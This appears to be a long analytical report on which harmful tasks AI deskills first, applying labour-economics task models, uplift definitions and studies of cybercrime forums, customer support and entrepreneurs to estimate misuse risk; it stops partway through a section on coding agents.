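# Which harmful tasks AI deskills first, and how well that predicts misuse

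## What it means for AI to deskill a harmful task

In the economics of work, deskilling is a fall in the skill a person needs to do a job, usually because a machine has taken over part of it. It makes the work cheaper and easier for newcomers to enter. Fraud, hacking and propaganda also take skill, and people who lack it have to learn it, pay someone who has it, or give up. Since chatbots that write fluent text and working code became publicly available in late 2022, researchers and governments have been asking whether AI deskills harmful activities too.

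Most of that debate is about whether AI adds new offenders or makes existing offenders more productive. Both can happen at once, and they are easy to confuse from the outside because either could cause a rise in the number of fraudulent emails. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential forecast, distinguished the two. It predicted that AI would expand the set of actors who can carry out a familiar attack, the rate at which they carry it out, and the range of targets worth attacking. Its reasoning was that if a system does a task more cheaply than a person, more people can afford the attack, and if extra copies of the system cost little, people who could already mount the attack can mount many more. Cheap and plentiful attacks would then make it worthwhile to target victims who were previously not worth the trouble.

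The forecast's example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one person. The attacker has to pick a valuable target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible. Automating part of this work could bring in attackers who do not speak the target's language and let experienced attackers send tailored messages in bulk.

### The terms, with a tax return

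A task, such as writing a message or debugging a program, is one unit of work within a larger activity. A harmful activity, such as a fraud or an intrusion, consists of several tasks. AI deskills a task or an activity when it lowers the skill a person needs to complete it. AI may make one task far easier but leave the whole activity about as hard as before, because the difficulty lay elsewhere.

A technology opens up an activity when it lets people complete something they could not have completed before. It speeds up an activity when people who could already complete it work faster, at lower cost or in greater volume. Tax software that asks questions in plain language and fills in the forms is a lawful example that can do both. It opens up filing for someone who has never studied tax law, if that person could not have filed a correct return before. It speeds up filing for an accountant who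 now finishes forty returns a week instead of at most ten. Which label applies therefore depends on the user and what they could have done otherwise, as well as on the technology.

The baseline is what the person could do without the AI system, for instance with internet search or bought services. Uplift is the gain over that baseline, so the choice of baseline can change the verdict. Without tax software, an untrained taxpayer might have managed with a paper form and a library guide, or might have paid an accountant. The software seems to provide a new ability if the comparison is with having no help, but only a way to save money if accountants are readily available.

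Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this into a formula for harmful activities. They divide the performance of a person working with AI by the performance of the same kind of person working without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

The person working without the AI system still has search engines, public documents and ordinary software, so the ratio measures what the system adds to these. The accountant's U is 40/10, or 4. For someone who could not do the activity at all without the system, the denominator is zero and U goes to infinity, which is the formal equivalent of opening up. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a flag for a new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

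A determined beginner with a year to spare seldom has exactly zero chance of success. If AI raises that chance from one in a thousand to one in ten, U is a finite 100, but for most practical purposes AI has opened up the activity. It seems better to treat opening up and speeding up as two ends of a scale, and to ask how skilled the participants behind any finding were at the start.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to what bad actors could do in the world. The AI company Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term,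 has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The word also presumes a gain, although a trial can find that AI made people perform worse.

### Needing less skill and losing skill

Deskilling can also mean that people lose a skill because a machine now exercises it for them, a usage common in medicine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. That study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found growths of the relevant kind in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three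 months after. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

The prospective trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* found no clear loss of skill. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, doctors' unassisted detection did not change significantly after a period of working with the software. The trial also illustrates the other meaning of deskilling, because the software reduced the skill that novices needed to reach a given result. While it was running, inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and experienced doctors showed no significant gain.

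Offenders who rely on AI may also lose skills, but that has little effect on who can commit a crime. From here on, "deskilling" means that an activity needs less skill.

### Why it matters who gains

Opening up changes how many people could do harm and who they are. Speeding up changes how much harm each of them does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a way to write this down. They break the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

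expected damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Opening up a harmful task increases the number of actors, while speeding it up mostly increases the number of attempts. A better-equipped expert may also succeed more often or reach richer victims.

Doubling any factor doubles the number of successful crimes only if the other factors stay the same, and newcomers lower the average success rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 offenders each make 50 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time, for 100 successful crimes. If AI doubles their attempts, the total is 200. If AI instead brings in another 100 people who try just as often but succeed only 0.2% of the time, the total is 110. For a volume crime like online fraud, many unskilled newcomers may therefore matter less than a modest gain for the professionals.

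Deskilling matters more than making experts more productive when a single success would be a catastrophe. If the few people with the skill to do something terrible don't want to do it, doubling their productivity changes nothing. The concern is how many others gain the ability. This is why discussions of biological weapons focus on novices.

Skilled groups still deserve attention. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level. But even a modest improvement could count for more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators report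 uplift separately for each kind of user, since an average over all users would hide this difference.

The remedies also differ. Police, banks and security firms know at least something about established offenders, so they can respond to a surge from a known group by watching it more closely or cutting off its payments. They have no such knowledge of people who have only just become capable. The useful controls for these people act earlier, at the AI system itself or at the steps that still require a supplier, a bank account or a laboratory. A government that wrongly predicts whether AI will create new offenders or make existing ones more active will misdirect much of its effort.

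### The claim that AI lowers the barrier

The usual view is that AI lowers the barrier to entry. The security technologist Bruce Schneier states it clearly in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, a 2026 Guardian essay. He separates skill, the knowledge of how to do something, from ability, the power to get it done. For most of history a person needed the skill to have the ability, but computers made it possible to have the ability without the skill.

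Schneier's essay starts in 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier considers this partly bravado, but doing damage did require skill at the time. Later, people derided as "script kiddies" ran attack tools that others had written, with little understanding of what the tools did. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier says AI continues this trend much faster, because most current systems can carry out attacks with minimal prompting.

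Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier attributes this to their long training, which instils an ethical code along with the skill. People who get the ability without the training are not bound by any profession's norms. Training may, however, do less to form character than to screen out reckless or impulsive people, who tend not to finish a medical degree. Either way, the people who gain the ability from AI differ from those who gained it through training.

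In the essay, Schneier does not estimate how many such people there are or how many would act. He also grants that AI systems do better in the hands of skilled attackers, which means they speed up experts too, and he leaves open which effect is larger. The history of script kiddies somewhat weakens the claim. If unskilled people could already download a working attack tool, AI has to outperform that tool before it lets them do anything new.

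In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined, among other questions, whether AI reduces skill barriers for newcomers to cybercrime or multiplies the output of experienced users. They collected nearly 98,000 AI-related threads, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a Cambridge archive of underground cybercrime forums, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI mostly helped experienced users. Coding assistants saved time for people who could already program, but gave low-skilled users little that ready-made scripts did not already provide. A further sample, running to July 2026, showed much wider use of AI for coding, along with many complaints from beginners who could not get useful results from it.

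The study is good evidence about the forums but weaker evidence about everyone else, because it leaves out states and serious organised crime, and a novice who succeeds alone with a chatbot has no particular reason to post about it. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with a large influx of newly capable hackers through those forums by mid-2026.

### Why "the barrier" is too coarse

Schneier and the forum researchers disagree less than it first appears, because "the barrier" can refer to several things. An activity with many steps has different kinds of requirements, so making one easier to meet doesn't necessarily let more people do the activity. Tax software, for example, does the arithmetic and chooses the forms, but it does not find missing receipts, and a taxpayer with unusual foreign income may still not know which answers to give. Someone with one salary and no deductions can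 complete the whole return with the software, while the person with foreign income may still be unable to, even though the arithmetic has become equally easy for both.

Cybercrime has the same structure, but offenders can buy many of the steps. Hughes and colleagues describe a trade that was already deskilled before generative AI arrived. Some groups specialise in gaining access to computers, others rent out networks of infected machines, and most offenders work with ready-made code and templates. Technical skill matters only marginally. The harder work is often dull, such as administration, managing customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. Following earlier work on the economics of cybercrime, Hughes and colleagues also distinguish between barriers that keep a person from starting and bottlenecks that later keep a business from growing. AI that writes code lowers a barrier that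 was already low for most offenders, but it does little to make getting paid easier.

Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* reports that some attacks are now within reach of criminals with little more than basic computing knowledge. It then cites experts who emphasise precision, awareness of context and access to resources, without reconciling the two claims. They can both be true if they describe different steps of an attack. There is also little reason to expect AI to help novices equally with every type of attack. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack, using estimates from human and simulated experts, and found no uniform pattern in which AI helped low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse.

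A usable claim about deskilling therefore has to specify the task, the person, the baseline, and whether that person can do the tasks that remain. This report starts with economic models of automation because they predict which tasks AI takes over and, based on the expertise the remaining tasks require, who can then enter an occupation. It then tests the prediction against scams, malware, biology and influence operations, each of which has a different mix of steps that are easy and hard to deskill. Finally, it covers how to measure uplift, including the thresholds AI companies set for it, and how to estimate risk from one step to the next.

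## How task models predict who can enter an occupation

Economists first asked which tasks a computer can do, a narrower question than who can enter an occupation. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which people perform without being able to state the rules. Adding up a column of figures is routine even if it takes training, and most adults can do some non-routine tasks, such as calming an angry customer. Programmers at the time had to spell out every step, so the three economists predicted that computers would take over routine tasks in both well-paid and badly paid jobs.

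Employment shrank in occupations with many routine tasks. Wages in these occupations fell in some cases and rose sharply in others, and the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks does not explain why. The distinction is also a poor guide to what AI can do, since current systems learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

### The cheapest capable worker or machine

Later models, above all those of Daron Acemoglu and Autor in 2011 and of Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo from 2018, compare costs instead. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, give the condition under which a machine takes a task. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

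w(h) / [γ(t) × f(h, r(t))] > R / φ(t)

The left side is the cost of having a person produce one unit of task t. The wage of a worker with skills h is w(h), and γ(t) is how productive people generally are at the task. The skill the task requires is r(t), and f measures how well the worker's skills match it. For someone who can barely do the task, f is close to zero, so the cost is very high. On the right side, R is the cost of renting a machine and φ(t) is how much of the task the machine completes. If the inequality holds for every available worker, a machine does the task. Otherwise, the cheapest worker does it.

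Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour and checks ten accounts in that time, which comes to $2 an account. Software that costs $5 an hour and checks 50 accounts does the same work for 10 cents an account, so it takes over the checking.

The formula also covers technology that helps people without replacing them. A better tool can raise γ, so people get more done in the same time. It can also lower r, the skill the task needs, and so deskill the task. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification.

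This rule treats each task separately, as if workers could do only the tasks they are best at and leave the rest to others. In most jobs and most crimes, people can't divide the work this way, so someone who can do nine tasks out of ten may still be unable to do the job.

### Tasks that come in bundles

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model an occupation as a bundle of tasks of differing difficulty. They assume that whoever takes the job must do every task that machines don't. One of their examples is filing travel receipts, which no profession specialises in. Even highly paid professionals do some of it themselves, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

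Expertise in the model is a single ladder. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. Entry therefore depends on the hardest task that still needs a person:

a worker can enter if max(e, A) ≥ d

Here e is the worker's expertise, d is the level of the occupation's hardest task, and A is the level up to which machines have taken over. All three lie between 0 and 1. A worker with e = 0.3 cannot enter an occupation with d = 0.6 when A is 0.4, or even when A is 0.5 and machines do most of the expert work. When A reaches 0.6, only tasks that anybody can do are left, so everyone qualifies, including this worker.

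Until automation reaches an occupation's hardest task, it makes the people already in the occupation more productive and raises their wages. Once it reaches that task, newcomers enter, and employment jumps as pay drops to the level of unskilled work.

If harmful activities follow a similar pattern, a long period in which AI helps only skilled offenders is weak evidence that novices will remain unable to carry them out. The real change would probably be more gradual than in the model, because people and machines both succeed at a task some of the time, whereas the model assumes that a person either can or cannot do it.

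### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson illustrate the model with two office jobs that computers changed greatly. In 1980 both consisted largely of routine work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and computed prices. A forecast based only on the share of routine tasks would have predicted similar futures for both.

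| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: real hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

For accounting clerks, software mostly removed the easier tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work, solving problems and making decisions, takes training. For inventory clerks, software removed the harder tasks of tracking and pricing and left counting, stocking and weighing. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

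Changes in demand could explain part of this. Online retail needed more people to handle stock, but higher demand would normally have raised inventory clerks' wages, and they fell. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that more productive accounting clerks may have met all the demand for their work, but that would have lowered their wages, which rose instead. Both wage changes fit a change in who was qualified.

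In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that automation can also lower the expertise an occupation requires and later raise it. Inventory systems made warehouse jobs at Amazon less expert. Robots may now take over much of the remaining manual work, which would leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### The evidence from 303 occupations

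A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 occupations that cover almost all US civilian employment. They combined task descriptions from government job catalogues dated 1977 and 2018 with census data on wages and employment for 1980 and 2018.

Their measure of expertise relies on specialists developing their own vocabulary. A word scores high if it is rare in ordinary reading and strongly indicates a particular field. "Elasticity" scores high because it usually signals economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it scores lower because it appears in law, medicine and journalism. A task's score is the average over the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders, measured across occupations.

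The measure is crude. "Mop" scored as an expert word, and the scores of rare words that children know had to be adjusted. Descriptions of management jobs are so vague ("prepare plans") that among managers a higher score goes with lower pay. Across all occupations, however, one extra unit of expertise was associated with wages about 16% higher in 1980 and 31% higher in 2018. Much of the link remained among occupations whose workers had similar levels of education.

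To identify which tasks had been removed or added, they used a language model that turns each task description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together. A 1977 task counts as removed if no 2018 task lies close to it, and a 2018 task counts as added if no 1977 task does. For file clerks, for instance, operating keypunch machines counts as removed and entering data into computer systems counts as added.

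Both main results match the model's predictions. A one-unit rise in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18% higher wages. Holding the number of tasks constant, a rise of a tenth of a unit was associated with about 5% lower employment over a decade. When an occupation lost expert tasks, wages fell and more people entered it. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both employment and pay rising in occupations that gained tasks. Autor and Thompson conclude that adding tasks works like an increase in demand for labour, while raising the required expertise works like a cut in supply.

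The employment result is more relevant to misuse than the wage result because it is the closest thing to a measure of entry, but it is also less secure. The change in expertise alone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in employment growth between occupations, so it is a poor guide to any particular occupation. The paper also reports a test that comes closer to cause and effect. It uses the change in expertise that each occupation would have seen if it had lost all its routine tasks to predict later changes in wages and employment. The prediction worked for wages. For employment, there was no clear effect across 300 occupations, and one appeared only after the exclusion of four occupations in which jobs had collapsed, including telephone operators.

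Autor and Thompson argue that these four don't fit the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some simple tasks for people. That reasoning is fair for studying jobs, but when the activity is harmful, a machine that does all of it is the most worrying case, because more people could get the result even as employment fell to zero.

In the model, the hardest remaining task determines who can enter an occupation, but the data used to test it measure average expertise. Removing easy tasks raises the average but not the maximum, so in the model it disqualifies nobody. Employers may have cut accounting jobs because they no longer needed people who spent most of their day on the easy tasks. Similarly, automating the easy parts of a fraud might leave some low-level helpers without a role, but it would not stop anyone who could already commit the fraud alone.

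### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extend the model to cover AI that assists people as well as AI that replaces them. They had language models rate the expertise that 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations require, with and without an AI assistant, and used the ratings to estimate how many additional workers would qualify for each occupation. The number rises with the expertise an occupation requires, then drops sharply near the top of the range. Few people fall just short of the highest requirements, so even a large reduction in them qualifies few additional workers.

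For harmful activities, this suggests that AI would create the most new offenders where the skill required is moderately high, though even a few new offenders in the most skilled activities could matter. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that occupations with nearly the same exposure to AI differ widely in how many newcomers they would gain. Counting the harmful tasks that AI can help with would similarly be a poor way to predict how many new offenders each activity would gain.

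Economists disagree about whether AI's larger effect is to let newcomers into an occupation or to make its experts more productive. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main calculation, productivity gains for experts outweigh the arrival of newcomers, and wage inequality rises. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI reduces inequality substantially, entirely because simplification lets less skilled workers compete for the same jobs. Both teams rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do for each task. The balance is uncertain even for lawful work, which has detailed records of jobs and pay, so confident claims about the balance in crime deserve suspicion.

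Data from after ChatGPT's release offer a partial check. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* describes an analysis by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI took over the less skilled tasks, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, the same analysis found no wage rise where AI lowered the expertise required.

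The employment prediction has done worse so far. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job postings, finds faster growth in jobs that AI has made more expert. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that these jobs are growing twice as fast as those that AI has made more accessible, and that their wage growth is 42% higher. The model predicts the opposite for the number of jobs. However, postings measure how many people employers want to hire, and many more may be able to do the work. Offenders don't need to be hired, so in crime the number of people able to do the work matters more than the number of vacancies.

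### From occupations to offences

The model can be applied to crime by treating a harmful activity as the occupation. Entry is then the number of people who can carry out the activity, and the wage is what a skilled offender can charge. If AI takes over the tasks that novices could not do, more people can carry out the activity and skilled offenders have to lower their prices. If AI takes over only the easy tasks, skilled offenders get more done, and their remaining skill is worth as much as before or more.

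The same task can require expertise in one job and be a minor chore in another. Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is the expert part of an editorial assistant's job but a minor chore for a professor. Likewise, writing a fluent message may be the hardest task for a fraudster who doesn't speak the victims' language but can manage everything else. A chatbot makes the fraud possible for this person, but it does much less for a native speaker who has no way to collect the money. Similarly, writing code was not the main obstacle for most of the offenders in the forum study by Hughes and colleagues.

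In principle, prices could show which of these is happening. If the price of a criminal service fell while the number of sellers grew, that would suggest AI is opening it up. But no census records what offenders earn or which tasks they perform. Researchers can see asking prices in online markets, but these aren't completed sales, and some of the sellers are frauds. A price may also rise because police have arrested the main suppliers, even though the skill required hasn't changed. The number of capable people is even harder to observe, because those who never offend go unrecorded.

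Fraud also lacks the customer demand in Autor and Thompson's model. They assume that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to increase its share of the economy. Fraud victims do not want more fraud, and they may become warier as attempts multiply. Offenders then compete for a limited number of people who can still be deceived, so higher productivity could leave room for fewer offenders.

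Some harmful activities have no market. Autor and Thompson (2026) state in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, that expertise has economic value only if it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. An attack meant to kill or frighten people may have no buyer, and so no price that would fall as the attack becomes easier. Low pay limits how many people enter an ordinary occupation, but it would not deter someone who wants the harm itself.

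Workers in the model take the best-paid job they qualify for, but most people who could commit fraud never do, for reasons that include conscience and the risk of prison. The model can therefore help estimate how many people could offend, but it is little help in predicting how many will. Because offenders risk arrest, they also have to do work that lawful occupations don't require, such as avoiding detection and finding partners who won't inform the police. If AI helps with the main activity but not with these tasks, a novice may be able to commit the crime but not get away with it.

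The ladder of expertise is another simplification. In part of their work, Hosseini and Lichtinger instead use the time it takes to retrain from one occupation to another, because a nurse can retrain as a doctor faster than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law demand similar expertise. Althoff and Reichardt use five separate kinds of skill, including verbal, technical and manual. Offenders also have different mixes of skills. Someone who programs well may be bad at winning a stranger's trust, so there is no single group of "novices" whom AI brings up to a given level.

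The assumption that a job is a fixed bundle of tasks fits crime least well. Employees have to accept a job more or less as it comes. Offenders are more like freelancers, because they can buy a difficult task from a specialist, choose a cruder method that avoids it, or switch to an easier crime. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that AI can change which tasks people group together by changing the cost of doing each task and of handing work to someone else. It adds that direct evidence on how AI is reshaping these bundles in real projects remains limited.

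A hard task is a weaker barrier than the task model implies when offenders can pay others to handle it, as they often can in ordinary cybercrime. The model should fit better when someone works alone, has little money, or plans something so serious that asking for help would risk exposure. These people have to do every task that AI leaves to them, so the hardest of those tasks is their main barrier.

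## Which kinds of task AI takes over first

If the hardest remaining task determines whether a lone novice can finish, it matters which tasks AI is likely to leave to the novice. Research on automation suggests that this depends on whether anyone has recorded how to do the task, how easy the result is to check, how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are, and whether the work happens on a screen or in the physical world. How hard people find a task is a poor guide. A chatbot can draft a legal memo, which takes a person years of training, but it can't carry a box upstairs, which most people can do without training.

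### Skill that nobody has written down

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns from the theory of the motorcar alone. Such know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. David Autor's 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* used this idea to explain the history of computerisation. MIT's summary of the paper calls the difficulty of automating flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense".

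Machine learning avoids much of the need to spell out rules by learning from examples. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email that refuses an employee a raise. A system that has seen enough workplace emails can learn to write it tactfully without anyone having to define tact.

Whether AI can take over a task now depends on whether people's practice has left a record to learn from. A good negotiator leaves thousands of emails, while almost nothing records how a potter senses that the clay is too wet. Researchers disagree about how much laboratory skill is unrecorded in this way. The record also has to be large enough. The customer-support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sometimes offered no suggestion on topics with too little data.

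### Cheap checks and cheap mistakes

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* divides tasks into easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn ones. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. For example, a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but it may still be unclear years later whether a shop should have moved to a different street.

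Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He argued that even this could be too high, because the early experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks. That warning about the experiments also applies to misuse, even if the growth forecast turns out badly wrong. A large gain on a short exercise with a marking scheme may not carry over to an activity where the person cannot tell what has gone wrong.

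Cheap checks also let the user try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all ten and keep one that passes. But a patient with ten conflicting diagnoses, three of them right, is hardly better off than with one. Repetition helps only when failures have minor consequences and the user can recognise a success. Attempts are also rarely independent in practice, since a system that makes an error on a problem once will often make it again.

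Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's 2017 criteria for tasks that suit machine learning already included tolerance for error. The full rubric has 21 items, according to MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017). According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), suitable tasks also give quick feedback, need no detailed explanation of the decision, and don't involve long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge.

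The criterion about long chains has held up least well. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer, now work alone for long stretches. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction to its coding agent set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users also delegate open-ended work. In its June Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that the median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products but a single prompt in the coding agent. This is evidence of delegation but not a good measure of the posts' quality.

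Feedback still matters for long tasks. Anthropic's January Economic Index report (2026) compares success rates on tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a person would need to do the task alone. When businesses sent tasks through the programming interface, success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that people in a chat break the task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Part of the gap may also come from which tasks people choose to bring to a chatbot. The data are from November 2025, and newer models will have changed both figures.

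### Work on a screen and work by hand

Microbiologists and radiologists both need long training, but AI covers more of radiologists' work. Anthropic's January data included about half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. Radiologists spend much of their time interpreting images and writing reports, and Claude had high success rates on both.

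In the June report, Anthropic found that workers in transport, food preparation and construction made up a smaller share of Claude users than of US employment. Usage is a weak measure of what a system can do, since a roofer has little reason to use a chatbot on the job. Better reasons to expect AI to take over physical work later are that it leaves less of a written record, each attempt uses up materials and time, and a mistake may only show at the end. A chatbot can explain a physical procedure and suggest what went wrong, but the person still has to perform it and describe the result accurately.

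### Trained beginners and struggling shopkeepers

The best-known evidence on who gains from AI help comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI tool read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth, ranked by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth did not resolve significantly more, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

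New agents improved faster as well. After two months, those who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the highly skilled ones, which fits the idea that the tool spread the best performers' habits. Some of the gain seems to have lasted even without the tool. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than they had before it arrived.

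Managers decided who got the tool first, so the main comparison was not randomised. A small randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reported much the same pattern from a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Weaker agents gained more in customer ratings and finished chats sooner. The top fifth got worse ratings and more dissatisfied customers, even though they used the assistant less than others, so relying on it too heavily probably doesn't explain the decline.

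These studies show that AI speeds up the weakest workers in a trained workforce. Even those agents had passed a hiring process, and new agents resolved about 1.8 problems an hour without AI, so they could already do the whole job, though slowly. The studies provide much less evidence about whether AI lets people do a job they otherwise could not do.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group a business assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to the published version, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. It made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they acted on,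 but did not seem to differ in what they asked or in the advice they got.

A support agent gets one suggestion for one customer and usually sees within minutes whether it helped, while a shopkeeper has to pick one of several plausible ideas and may wait weeks for the result. A better model would presumably give less bad advice, so the losses might be smaller today, but the shopkeeper would still have to know which advice suited the shop.

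### When the user has to judge the output

In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of split. They reviewed a dozen studies and looked at what the user had to do in each: formulate a request, judge the answer, and edit it. AI tends to narrow differences in ability when the request is ready-made, the answer is easy to judge, and little editing is needed. When judging and editing require knowledge of the field, experts do both faster and more accurately, and AI can widen their lead.

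In one study, a system proposed billing codes from medical records. All the coders became more productive, but the experienced ones gained more because they could rule out wrong codes faster. In another, mutual fund analysts received an algorithm's rating of each fund and had to explain their own recommendation. Their explanations got worse, especially those of junior analysts, who had trouble fitting the algorithm's factors into an argument.

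The experiment in the review that comes closest to showing AI opening up a task to beginners had people use an early language model to copy a web page. Of 50 non-programmers, 95% finished, in about the same time as professional programmers. They could judge the result by eye, by comparing their page with the original. Nobody tested qualities that a beginner could not judge by looking, such as whether the page was secure.

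AI can also raise the skill needed for the remaining work. One company used an AI phone system to identify customers who might want a credit card, and left the selling to people. The best sales agents were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the worst, apparently because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions their training had not covered.

Crowston and Bolici expected differences in prompt-writing skill to matter, but found no study in which that skill gave experienced workers an advantage. Overall, they see a pattern in which people with too little skill can't use the output, people with moderate skill gain, and people with a lot of skill gain less. They built this account from the studies it explains, so it is expected to fit them, but it also fits the Kenyan experiment, which was not among them.

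### What is left of the job

The January Anthropic report tried to measure deskilling across the whole US economy. Its researchers trained a model to estimate, from a task's description, how many years of schooling the task requires. The average was 13.2 years for all tasks and 14.4 years for tasks that people bring to Claude. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would need less schooling on average.

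Whether AI takes over the more skilled or less skilled tasks varies by occupation. It would plan tours and work out costs for travel agents, who would still print tickets and collect payment. Property managers would no longer do bookkeeping or compare rents, but would still negotiate contracts and secure loans. Under Autor and Thompson's model, more people could then work as travel agents and fewer as property managers.

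The calculation removes a task entirely once it appears often enough in the usage data, even though Claude may fail at it. In the same data, Claude's success rate fell from 70% on tasks that need less than a high-school education to 66% on college-level tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that schooling is also a rough stand-in for expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker, for example, scores low on schooling, but few people should try it untrained.

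The measure is even worse for crime. Collecting payment scores only 11.5 years, among the lowest of the travel agent's tasks, but it may be a fraudster's hardest task.

### Novices with agents

Most of the studies so far gave people suggestions, and agents change the calculation for beginners. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) models the gain from a conversational assistant as:

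gain = γ × s − r

Here s is the developer's skill in a programming language, from 0 to 1, γ is how strongly the assistant amplifies that skill, and r is the effort of dealing with the assistant. Suppose γ is ten hours and r is two. A developer with s = 0.8 saves six hours. Any developer with s below 0.2 loses time by using the assistant, and one with s = 0.1 loses an hour.

Developers can also use an agent, which writes, runs and debugs code from a plain-language description. They then no longer need enough skill to adapt each suggestion, which in the model can make unfamiliar programming languages worth attempting. They still have to check the work, which is easier for stronger developers.

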